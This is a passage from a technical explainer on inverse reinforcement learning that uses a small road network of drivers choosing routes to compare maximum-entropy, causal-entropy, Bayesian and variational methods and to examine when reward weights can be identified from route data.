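The forward pass starts all trips at A, splits them by these probabilities, and records the share that uses each link. Two thirds of trips use A→B, two thirds use C→D, and one third use each of the other links. Multiplying each link's features by its share and adding the results gives predicted averages of 10 minutes and 0.667 lights.

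The update multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds the result to the weights. The observed averages are 0.036 minutes higher than predicted and 0.045 lights lower, so with a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.036 per minute and −0.045 per light. The first step moves the weight on minutes in the wrong direction because drivers who avoid lights take longer trips. Until the weight on lights is negative enough to account for the extra minutes, some of them are counted as a taste for driving.

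| Steps taken | Weight per minute | Weight per light | Predicted minutes | Predicted lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.000 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.036 | −0.045 | 10.039 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.006 | −0.119 | 10.044 | 0.638 |
| At the solution | −0.200 | −0.500 | 10.036 | 0.622 |

The weight on minutes turns negative at the sixth step, and after a hundred steps both weights are within 0.01 of the true values. The averages settle much sooner. After five steps they are within 0.01 minutes and 0.02 lights of the observed values, although the modeled drivers still slightly prefer longer trips. An observer who wants to recover the weights, and not just imitate the traffic well, has to match the totals very closely.

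Starting from zero weights is harmless here because the network has no loops. In a network with loops, the number of routes is infinite, and so is Z at zero weights. Ziebart and colleagues run the backward pass for a large fixed number of rounds, which excludes routes above a certain length. They acknowledge that Z can diverge even when all rewards are negative, as it did in the network of three junctions. They argue that Z can't diverge at the maximum-entropy weights, because every recorded trip ends after finitely many moves. The search can still pass through weights where Z diverges before it reaches the solution.

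### Random transitions and causal entropy

So far, a driver who chooses a road always reaches its end. Now suppose a driver can take a ring road, which always takes 10 minutes, or a road with a lifting bridge, which takes 5 minutes if the bridge is down and 50 if it is up. Both are equally likely, and the driver finds out only on reaching the bridge. At −0.2 per minute, the ring road is worth −2 and the bridge road is worth −1 or −10, which averages −5.5, so few drivers should take the bridge road.

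For such cases, the 2008 paper gives an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its random transitions. Ziebart and colleagues state that the approximation assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Here the ring road gets a weight of exp(−2) = 0.135. The bridge road gets 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.184, almost all of it from trips on which the bridge is down. The approximation therefore predicts that 58% of drivers take the bridge road.

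Gleave and Toyer explain this risk-seeking bias. For a transition with probability 0.5, the formula subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the trajectory's reward, as if the driver could accept that loss to have the bridge down. In the resulting distribution over trajectories, the bridge is down on about 8,100 trips for every one on which it is up, a ratio no driver could produce by choosing roads.

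Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories causes a related problem. That entropy is the sum of the entropy of the driver's choices and the entropy from the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours moves with unpredictable outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy". The resulting distribution over trajectories may also be impossible to achieve. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that it may not factor into a policy and the environment's actual transition probabilities.

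Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the first part. Causal entropy is the average over trips of

−Σ ln p(move at step t | what the driver has seen up to step t).

"Causal" means that later events, such as the position of the bridge, can't influence earlier choices. Maximising causal entropy subject to the same feature totals gives the recursion

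v(s) = ln Σ exp( r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ),

where the outer sum runs over moves a and the inner sum over the places s′ to which a move may lead. The difference from the 2008 form lies in the order of averaging. The 2010 form averages the values of the outcomes, which makes the bridge road worth −5.5 and sends 2.9% of drivers over it. The 2008 form averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm. That makes the bridge road worth −1.69, better than the ring road.

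The 2010 paper also proves the worst-case guarantee for this setting, in which the forecaster predicts each move from what has happened so far. It then tests the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five imperfect 100-step attempts at hovering as training data. Choosing costs so that the demonstrations beat every alternative by a margin produced a poor controller, because no optimal flight matched the demonstrated features. The optimal controller for the costs learned by maximum causal entropy performed better than the demonstrations.

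If every move has only one possible outcome, the environment adds no entropy and the 2008 and 2010 forms are identical. The remaining calculations again assume this case.

### Why the random-utility model gives the same probabilities

The two accounts start from different premises but predict the same routes. With γ = 1, the values of the places along the way cancel in the random-utility model, which leaves

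P(route) = exp([total observed reward − v(A)]/α).

This is the maximum-entropy formula, with Z = exp(v(A)/α) and multipliers equal to the feature weights divided by α. Route data therefore determine only the ratio of the weights to α, so an observer can set α = 1 as the unit of reward.

With γ below 1, the values no longer cancel, because each place in the middle contributes +γv and −v. Kang proves a general theorem that covers this case and random transitions too. It compares the random-utility driver with a driver who has no hidden information, chooses at random, and receives a bonus for the entropy of each choice. Let xᵢ be the value of move i without its hidden part, and let qᵢ be the probability that the second driver gives it. This driver maximises

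Σ qᵢ xᵢ − α Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

At the maximum, xᵢ − α ln qᵢ − α − η = 0, where η is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So qᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢ/α), which is the softmax rule. Substituting this back gives a maximum of α ln Σ exp(xᵢ/α), which is the log-sum recursion. Both drivers' values therefore satisfy the same recursion, which has only one solution for γ below 1. The drivers then have the same values, the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of trajectories from any given start. Kang, who sets α = 1, concludes that the two models cannot be told apart from recorded behaviour.

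The theorem requires the hidden parts to be independent across moves and over time, and to follow a Gumbel distribution whose scale equals the weight on entropy. Kang also sets their mean to zero but remarks that another mean would leave choices unchanged. That is true for an agent who never stops choosing, because the mean then adds the same constant to every option. On a trip that ends, the mean is added once per move, so it adds more to routes with more moves when it is positive. In the example, a standard Gumbel distribution, whose mean is 0.577, would raise the share of ABCD from 37.8% to 52.0%, because that route has one more move than the others. An observer can correct for this by including the number of links among the features.

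The two estimation methods also differ when there is discounting. Rawat and Rust treat matching discounted feature totals as equivalent to maximising the likelihood. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the two are equivalent for γ below 1 only if the likelihood is modified by raising the probability of the move at step t to the power γ^t, which gives later moves less influence. Both estimation methods find the true weights with unlimited data from drivers who fit the model, but they can give different answers on the same finite sample.

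### Whether entropy belongs to the driver or to the modeller

The second driver in the theorem has an odd preference, accepting a worse road in order to be less predictable. Rawat and Rust object that "it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy" of their choices. They argue that people care how they choose only because it affects the rewards they get. The random-utility model gives the entropy term a more natural meaning, as the average hidden part of the moves that drivers choose. At B, both equal 0.682.

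Another defence, which Rawat and Rust also discuss, interprets entropy as a cost of information. In a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay, a person decides how much to learn about the options before choosing, and the resulting choices follow the softmax rule. The model covers a single choice, and extending it to a whole trip would require adding the driver's changing beliefs to the state.

The objection applies to some accounts of the method but not to the original derivation. Gleave and Toyer describe a demonstrator who receives an entropy bonus, which they use to represent random mistakes. In the 2008 paper, the observer uses entropy as the criterion for choosing a distribution, and the driver need not value entropy or know about it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) takes the same position, calling the result "the least biased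 explanation of the data".

This reply succeeds, but it weakens the case for using the weights in forecasts. The derivation summarises behaviour on one network, using totals observed there. If the city closes the link from B to D, nobody has yet observed the new totals, and the principle gives no reason why the old multipliers should still apply. They will apply if they measure drivers' stable preferences, but the approach was meant to avoid that kind of assumption about drivers. Gleave and Toyer write that treating the multipliers as reward weights is "(somewhat) justified", because the recursion resembles the Bellman equation.

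The approach also assumes more than the feature totals. With all weights at zero, it gives every route equal probability. Two of the three routes on the map start by going to B, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will go there. That equal probability is a substantive assumption, and it depends on which routes the observer counts as distinct.

### How quickly the estimate improves with data

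Classical statistics describes how the error in the weights shrinks as the number of trips becomes very large. In the example, the covariances of the feature totals give standard errors of about 0.08 per minute and 0.14 per light for 1,000 trips. A true weight of −0.2 per minute would be two and a half standard errors from zero. Halving these standard errors takes four times as many trips.

Such calculations are exact only as the number of observed trips, n, goes to infinity. For finite samples, earlier guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning bounded the excess loss by an amount that fell only as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that falls as 1/n once n is large enough. Reducing the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many trips instead of a hundred times as many. Their result applies when rewards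 are weighted sums of features, trips have a limited number of moves, and the data can identify the feature weights.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's true probability and its estimated one. With two features and drivers who fit the model, the classical formula gives a loss of about 1/n for n trips, or 0.001 for 1,000 trips. If the drivers do not fit the model, the estimate approaches the best distribution that the features allow, and the difference between their losses falls as 1/n.

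The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n. A matching lower bound shows that, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the upper and lower bounds may differ. Maximum likelihood and feature matching also give different estimates on finite samples in this case, and the likelihood may have several peaks while the feature-matching problem has only one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can then be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

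Their measure of error in the weights counts each error according to how much it changes the predicted trips. In the example, making both penalties too small changes the route shares very little, so the measure counts this as a small error. For the same reason, gradient ascent came close to the observed averages in five steps but needed a hundred to find the weights. A planner who needs the penalty for a minute on its own will need more trips than one who only wants to predict traffic on the same roads.

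## The view that drivers make errors and the reward should be a probability distribution

The maximum-entropy derivation doesn't explain why drivers at the same junction choose differently. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that drivers want the best route but sometimes pick a worse one by mistake. Under this approach, an observer should also report a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. These two ideas usually appear together, but neither requires the other. An observer who believes that drivers make mistakes can still report one set of weights, and an observer who believes that drivers choose perfectly on private information can report a distribution.

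### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents their beliefs before seeing any trips. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded trips under a given reward. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result so it adds up to 1 gives the posterior, which represents what the observer should believe after seeing the trips.

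The likelihood assumes that the driver is trying to earn the highest total reward and follows the same rule throughout. Let q*(s,s′) be the reward for a move plus the total that would follow if the driver made every later choice optimally. The probability of the move is

p(s′|s) = exp(q*(s,s′)/α) / Z(s).

A small α expresses confidence in the driver's ability to choose well. Many papers work with 1/α and call it the rationality coefficient.

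For these probabilities to add up to 1, Z(s) must be the sum of the exponentials over all moves available at s. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant, but it changes with the reward, and ignoring this can give absurd results. Suppose ten drivers all take ABCD, and the observer knows that a minute is worth −0.2. With Z held constant and α = 1, a weight of 0 per light is seven times as probable as −0.5, although every driver avoided the lights. Later papers, such as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), write out the full sum, as do the calculations below.

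Ramachandran and Amir give each place its own reward and suggest priors for different kinds of problems. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of possible rewards. A Gaussian or Laplace prior is better if most places probably have rewards near zero. If a few places are goals, a Beta prior can concentrate on very high and very low rewards. For adventure games, they also tried a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, and it gave more accurate estimates than the priors that treat each reward separately.

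The Laplace prior connects this work to earlier methods. Ng and Russell's linear program looks for the reward that gives the observed policy the widest margin over the alternatives. It can also include a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each reward, to favour simple rewards, and the logarithm of the Laplace prior falls in the same way. Ramachandran and Amir state, without proof, that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The penalty matches clearly, but the margin matches less closely. With two moves and a margin of m, the log-probability of the better move is −ln(1 + exp(−m/α)), which levels off as m grows, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps rising in proportion to m. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea and show that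 most earlier algorithms can be written as a search for the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood, which still gives a single estimate rather than a distribution.

An observer with the whole posterior can summarise it to suit the purpose. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for acting on the driver's behalf is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. The total reward of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so averaging it over the posterior replaces each unknown reward with its mean.

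They tested the method on randomly generated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's and led to better policies. Neither expert's errors followed the softmax rule, so even an inaccurate model of errors was more useful than assuming there were none.

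### Drivers who err now but plan to choose perfectly later

The error-based likelihood and the random-utility model both use the softmax rule, but they apply it to different values. Skalse and Abate (2024) define both in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The error-based rule uses values from the ordinary Bellman equation, which takes the maximum at each later place. The random-utility model uses values from the log-sum recursion, which also assigns value to having several options.

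In the example, with α = γ = 1, the two rules give the same probabilities at B because no choices remain after it: 57.4% of drivers go through C. The probabilities differ at A. Under the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of B is that of the best route onward, −1.2, so going to B is worth −2.2 and going to C is worth −2.3. Under the error-based rule, 52.5% of drivers therefore go to B. Under the log-sum recursion, the value of B is −0.646, because the direct road to D is sometimes better for private reasons, and 65.8% of drivers go to B.

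The error-based rule is odd because it describes drivers who may make a mistake at any junction but who plan as if they will make none at later junctions. A driver who foresaw these mistakes would value B at the average of its two onward totals, weighted by how often they choose each, and would be slightly less likely to go to B than to C.

| What the driver expects at B | Value of B | Share going from A to B |
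|---|---|---|
| To choose the better road using private information | −0.646 | 65.8% |
| To choose the better road on recorded features | −1.200 | 52.5% |
| To choose the worse road 42.6% of the time | −1.328 | 49.3% |

Skalse and Abate suggest that the log-sum recursion could also describe people with limited rationality, who avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. Someone might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections they could miss. But the recursion does not capture this caution well. A driver at B can take the wrong road, while a driver at C has only one road, yet the recursion raises the value of B and leaves C unchanged. Raising the value of B makes sense if drivers have good reasons for using the extra option, but an option they use by mistake should lower it.

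### What the wrong likelihood does to the weights

The difference matters much more for the estimated weights than for the predicted shares. Suppose drivers have private information, as in the random-utility model, and the observer has unlimited data but uses the error-based likelihood. At B, the log-odds of going through C are 0.3, so the weight of one minute minus the weight of one light must be 0.3. At A, the log-odds of going to B are 0.654, and the error-based model sets them equal to the weight of two minutes minus the weight of one light. Solving the two equations gives +0.354 per minute and +0.054 per light, so the observer concludes that drivers enjoy both delays and traffic lights.

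| Why drivers vary | Likelihood used | Weight per minute | Weight per light | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Log-sum | −0.200 | −0.500 | ABCD |
| Private information | Error-based | +0.354 | +0.054 | ABCD |
| Errors | Error-based | −0.200 | −0.500 | ABCD |
| Errors | Log-sum | −0.754 | −1.054 | ACD |

Every weight in the two mismatched rows is off by 0.554, the value that the log-sum recursion adds at B for the second option. Both likelihoods fit the data perfectly in all four rows, so the mismatch can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

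The error-based likelihood identifies the best route in both cases. Its weights always make the most common move at each place the best one, so it identifies the best moves whenever drivers choose them most often. The log-sum likelihood gives the wrong route when drivers make errors. This agrees with a general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the error-based model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about behaviour, followed by the maximum-causal-entropy model and then the model that assumes perfect choices.

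A forecast requires more than finding the best route on today's roads. If minutes had a positive weight, roadworks that delay traffic between B and C would make ABCD more popular. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild mistakes in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

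A prior that rules out positive weights and is otherwise neutral can hide the problem. The most probable weights become 0 per minute and −0.51 per light, which imply that drivers don't care about time, even though they look plausible.

### A posterior from ten trips

Bayes' theorem does not require the error-based likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues call the framework flexible because a different model of the expert only changes the likelihood. In one of the models they list, the expert chooses perfectly except for a few isolated lapses.

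Suppose that three of ten trips follow ABD, three follow ACD and four follow ABCD. The observer knows that a minute is worth −0.2 and initially considers three weights for a light equally probable: 0, −0.5 and −1. For each weight, the formula for route shares gives the probability of each route under the log-sum likelihood with α = γ = 1. The product of the ten trips' probabilities is the likelihood of that weight. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the posterior.

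| Weight per light | P(ABD) | P(ACD) | P(ABCD) | Likelihood relative to the highest | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.378 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

After ten trips, the most probable weight is the true one, −0.5, but its probability is below one half. ABCD is the best route under the posterior mean of −0.53, but there is a 27% chance that drivers don't mind lights at all, in which case ACD would be better by 0.4, or two minutes of driving. A single estimate of −0.5 would not show this risk. With 100 trips in the same proportions, the posterior probabilities would be 0.02, 0.86 and 0.12.

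The error-based likelihood gives a different posterior from the same ten trips: 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. It assigns less value to having a second option at B, so it takes a stronger dislike of lights to explain why seven of the ten drivers went there. The posterior describes uncertainty about the weights, assuming the likelihood is correct. It includes uncertainty about which likelihood to use only if the observer puts a prior on that too.

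### Drawing samples from the posterior

When several weights can each take many values, the observer can't list every combination. The usual solution is to draw samples with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm with the log-sum likelihood. The algorithm starts from a set of weights and proposes a new set by adding normally distributed noise. It computes the expected value function under the proposed weights for every destination, and from these the probability of every recorded trip. Then it divides the posterior at the proposed weights by the posterior at the current ones. If the ratio is at least 1, the algorithm moves to the proposed weights. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. The constant that makes the posterior add up to 1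 cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it.

The ten-trip example shows why this works. Suppose the walk moves among the three weights for a light and proposes each move as often as its reverse. It accepts a move from −0.5 to −1 with probability 0.82 and always accepts the reverse move. If the walk spends 40% of its time at −0.5 and 33% at −1, it makes the two moves equally often, because 0.40 × 0.82 ≈ 0.33 × 1. The same holds for the other pairs, so once the walk visits the weights in these proportions, it continues to do so.

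For Fortaleza, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used two features, the length of the shortest path between sensors and the average travel time, which they put on comparable scales. They chose a flat prior over non-negative weights and ran the chain for 10,000 iterations. The posterior means were about 0.00008 for distance and 13.67 for time. They conclude that drivers care mainly about time at rush hour, when the shortest path is often not the fastest. That is plausible, but the distance weight is at the edge of what the prior allows. The value that best fits the data may be on the other side of zero, possibly because the model leaves something out, as it did in the example where the prior hid a positive weight on minutes.

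A flat prior without an upper limit can also fail to produce a valid posterior. If all ten drivers had taken ABCD, the likelihood would keep rising as the penalty for a light grew. The posterior would then have an infinite total, so it could not be a probability distribution. Some variety in the drivers' routes would prevent this, as would a prior that makes extreme weights improbable.

### Avoiding repeated planning

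Solving the drivers' planning problem for every proposal takes a lot of computation. If all 272 sensors serve as destinations, 10,000 proposals require computing up to 2.7 million value functions.

Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation for the error-based likelihood with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It changes the rewards in small steps and stores the best policy. A small change in the rewards often leaves the best policy unchanged, and then the new values are weighted sums of the new rewards. In the example, going through C remains the best choice at B as long as the weight of a light is below −0.2, so the value of B stays at −1.2. When the best policy does change, a few rounds of updates to the old one are usually enough to find the new one. The log-sum recursion has no such shortcut, because any change in the weight of a light changes the value of B.

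Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, under a uniform prior, the walk reaches the posterior quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so they argue that this is no real restriction. But it changes the likelihood unless α is rescaled to compensate. With α fixed, the condition limits how much more probable the data can make one reward than another, so the guarantee covers only cases where the data provide little information about the reward.

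Bajgar and colleagues turned the calculation around in a method called ValueWalk. Getting from rewards to action values means solving the planning problem, but the reverse takes one step:

r(s,s′) = q*(s,s′) − γ max over s″ of q*(s′,s″).

If going from A to B has a value of −2.2 and the best move at B has a value of −1.2, the reward for the link from A to B must be −1.0. ValueWalk therefore proposes action values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood directly from these values and derives the rewards only to evaluate the prior. The change of variables calls for a correction factor, but Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference in practice. Because every step is simple, they can also compute the slope of the posterior and use it to make long moves that the chain is still likely to accept.

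They compared the methods on grids of different sizes, measuring how many seconds each took per effective sample. The number of effective samples is adjusted for the similarity of successive samples.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The middle row shows that much of this speedup came from using slopes, but working with action values still made the method 24 times as fast. On the smallest grid, where the samples were checked, the two methods gave matching posteriors.

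This trick does not work directly for a reward built from a few features. ValueWalk needs as many unknown rewards as action values. The example has five links and therefore five action values, but only two weights. Most sets of five action values imply link rewards that no pair of weights can produce. An observer could give each link its own reward and use a prior that favours rewards close to a weighted sum of minutes and lights, but that is a different model with more unknowns.

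### Approximating the posterior with a formula

Sampling remains slow on large problems. On three simulated control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL, an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar, took one to five minutes. AVRIL is a variational method, which means it searches a convenient family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. But it keeps only one estimate of the action values, which makes its posterior for the rewards too narrow.

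*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution to the action values. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that gives the pair's position relative to other pairs. Pairs that are close together have highly correlated values. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the action values, and the method derives a distribution for the rewards from it by the same subtraction as ValueWalk.

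The subtraction involves a maximum, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation, which takes the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. A second approximation gives the average softmax probability when the values are uncertain. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions probable while keeping the distribution of rewards close to the prior.

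Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. The 90% intervals, which should contain the true reward 90% of the time, did so in 90.1% of states with the new method, 88.8% with ValueWalk and 52.1% with AVRIL. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the posterior mean scored 70.8 with the new method, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL. The approximation was weaker for unlikely but bad outcomes. Policies designed to do well in the worst 10% of cases scored 49.7 in those cases with the new method and 62.1 with ValueWalk. The new method also learned two Atari games from screen images, which no earlier Bayesian method had done, and scored close to a leading method that gives only a single estimate.

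A posterior also helps an observer decide what data to collect next. When the method could choose where further demonstrations on the grids started, it learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

The experts in these tests were simulations that followed the softmax rule, and in the main experiments the method used their true rationality coefficient. The results show that the approximation works, but not that people make errors in this way. In a separate test with wrong coefficients, it was generally safer to assume that the expert was slightly less rational than it really was. With few demonstrations, this even gave better predictions than the true coefficient. The coefficient α matters when the prior favours rewards of a certain size, because it then determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior. Under a flat prior,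 changing α would only rescale the reward weights.

### Rewards that vary after the choice

A driver who maximises the average reward takes into account only the mean effect of luck that comes after the choice, such as a blocked road or a run of green lights. Bajgar and colleagues allow for such luck in the 2026 paper and remark that demonstrations therefore give information only about the mean of each random payoff.

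Suppose the link from A to C takes one minute on half of all days and seven minutes on the rest, and drivers can't tell which until they are on it. The average is still four minutes, so at −0.2 per minute the link's average reward doesn't change, and neither do the predicted routes. The observer can't learn from the routes how much the travel time varies, but doesn't need to know this to estimate the weights.

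This holds only if drivers are indifferent to risk, caring about the average reward and not how much it varies. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, although people are often sensitive to risk. A driver with a train to catch may plan for a slow day by treating the link as if it always took seven minutes. If all drivers did this, ACD would be worth −2.9 to them instead of −2.3, and its share under the random-utility model would fall from 34.2% to 22.2%. An observer who recorded only average times would then estimate +0.4 per minute and +0.1 per light. On a network with enough different routes, the observer could avoid this by recording the spread of travel times as a separate feature and estimating its weight along with the others.

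## Which rewards can be told apart from route data

An observer who knows how drivers choose and has recorded unlimited trips may still be unable to identify their reward, because different rewards can lead to the same routes in the same proportions. In the example, the observer could infer weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per light from the route shares only by setting α = γ = 1 and assuming that drivers care about no other feature. Without those assumptions, many other rewards fit the data equally well.

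### The scale of the weights

With γ = 1, it follows from the formula for route shares that the data determine only the ratios β/α. The same holds for any γ. Suppose v solves the log-sum recursion for some α and β, and multiply both α and β by a positive number b. Then bv solves the new recursion, because b cancels inside the exponentials:

bα ln Σ exp([b r(s,s′) + γ b v(s′)]/(bα)) = b v(s).

The value of every move is now b times as large, and so is α, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

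Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues state this result for any nonzero b, but b is the scale of a Gumbel distribution, so it must be positive. The formulas give the same probabilities for b = −1, with α = −1 and weights of +0.2 and +0.5. The log-sum then approximates a minimum instead of a maximum, so the model describes drivers who enjoy delays and seek the lowest reward. The data can't rule out such drivers, so the sign of the weights depends on the assumption that people seek reward.

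The scale α does not affect comparisons between weights within one group. Whatever α is, drivers dislike a light as much as 2.5 minutes of travel. If tolls have a weight of −0.25 per euro, a minute is as bad as a toll of 0.80 euros and a light is as bad as a toll of 2 euros. Comparing weights across groups is harder because the hidden parts may differ in size. Suppose evening drivers have estimated weights of −0.1 for minutes and −0.25 for lights, half those of morning drivers. They may mind minutes and lights half as much as morning drivers do, or they may mind them just as much and have hidden parts twice as large.

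### Rewards that differ by a potential

Suppose A is at a height of 0 metres, B at 30, C at 10 and D at 20. A link's net climb is the height at its end minus the height at its start. One group of drivers cares only about minutes and lights, while another also enjoys climbing, at +0.05 per metre, and dislikes descending at the same rate.

| Link | Net climb (m) | Reward, first group | Reward, second group |
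|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 30 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| A→C | 10 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| B→C | −20 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| B→D | −10 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| C→D | 10 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Every route from A to D has a net climb of 20 metres, so the second group's total reward is higher by exactly 1.0 on all three routes. The two groups therefore choose the same routes in the same proportions, even though their rewards differ and the second group's reward for driving from A to B is positive. The weight of net climb cannot be estimated from their trips, however many are observed.

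Height is an example of a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each place. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change to a reward in 1999 and called it potential shaping. In general it replaces r(s,s′) with

r(s,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Kang proves that shaping leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If v was the old expected value function, the new one is v − Φ. To check this, insert it in the value of a move:

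r(s,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[v(s′) − Φ(s′)] = q(s,s′) − Φ(s).

All moves from s lose the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels when the driver compares them. The log-sum also falls by Φ(s), so v − Φ solves the recursion. The value at the destination is always zero, so Φ must be zero there too. With γ = 1, this restricts nothing, because measuring all heights from D leaves every net climb unchanged. With γ below 1, plain net climb no longer has the required form, and its weight can affect the route shares.

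Shaping is also the only ambiguity that remains once the observer knows α, γ and where each move leads. The softmax rule says that α ln p(s′|s) = q(s,s′) − v(s). Writing out q and rearranging gives

r(s,s′) = α ln p(s′|s) + v(s) − γv(s′).

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) state in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the formula produces a reward that fits the observed choices whichever function of place is used as v, and that no other rewards fit. Two rewards with the same choice probabilities can therefore differ only in the v terms, that is, by a potential. According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues did so for the entropy-regularised model.

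In the example, the formula lets the observer choose v(A), v(B) and v(C) freely, so the data leave three of the five link rewards undetermined. On a network with 3,000 junctions and 7,000 links, trips to one destination would leave about 3,000 numbers undetermined. Trips to other destinations don't help when γ = 1, because a potential adds the same amount to every route between the same two places.

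### Features that rise and fall together

The observer might record uphill metres instead of net climb, on the theory that drivers dislike climbing but don't mind going down.

| Route | Minutes | Lights | Net climb (m) | Uphill metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 10 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| ACD | 9 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| ABCD | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Uphill metres vary between routes, but on each route they are 70 less than ten times the minutes. The 70 is the same for every route and cancels when routes are compared, so the data determine only the weight of a minute plus ten times the weight of an uphill metre, which must equal −0.2. Drivers may give time a weight of −0.2 per minute and not care about hills, ignore time and give hills a weight of −0.02 per metre, or mind both a little.

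This is potential shaping again. On each link, the uphill metres minus ten times the minutes equals the difference between its two ends in a potential that is 0 at A, −20 at B, −30 at C and −70 at D, so trips between other pairs of places on these roads don't help either. Return trips from D to A don't help if the roads are as fast in that direction, because each route then takes as many minutes as it does from A to D and has 20 fewer uphill metres. The observer needs a different road, such as a long flat one.

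The general test uses a matrix with one row for each pair of routes that share a start and a destination, containing the differences in their feature totals. With K features, the data can determine all the weights, for a given α, if and only if this matrix has rank K, meaning that no weighted sum of its columns is zero in every row, unless all the weights in the sum are zero. For minutes and lights, comparing ABD and ABCD with ACD gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, −1), which have rank 2. Uphill metres add a third column of 10 and 20, ten times the first, so the rank stays at 2. With only three routes, no choice of features could raise it to 3.

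Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a version of this condition that also covers moves with random outcomes, using the curvature of the function that the estimation method minimises. If each move has only one possible outcome and all trips share a starting point, the curvature matrix is the covariance matrix of the feature totals, divided by α. If outcomes are random, only the variation that comes from drivers' choices counts, so a feature that varies only by chance contributes nothing. Two sets of weights predict the same trips exactly when the function is flat along the line between them. The flat directions are the same at every set of weights, so an observer can look for them with all weights at zero, before recording any trips.

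This explains why a short list of features removes so much ambiguity. Any potential is possible if each link can have its own reward, but a weighted sum of minutes and lights allows only the potentials that such a sum can produce. Here there are none, because no combination of the two has equal totals on all three routes. But the short list is an assumption, and a good fit does not confirm it. If drivers ignored time and minded hills at −0.02 per metre, an observer who recorded only minutes and lights would still estimate −0.2 per minute and fit the data perfectly.

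### When the ambiguity changes a forecast

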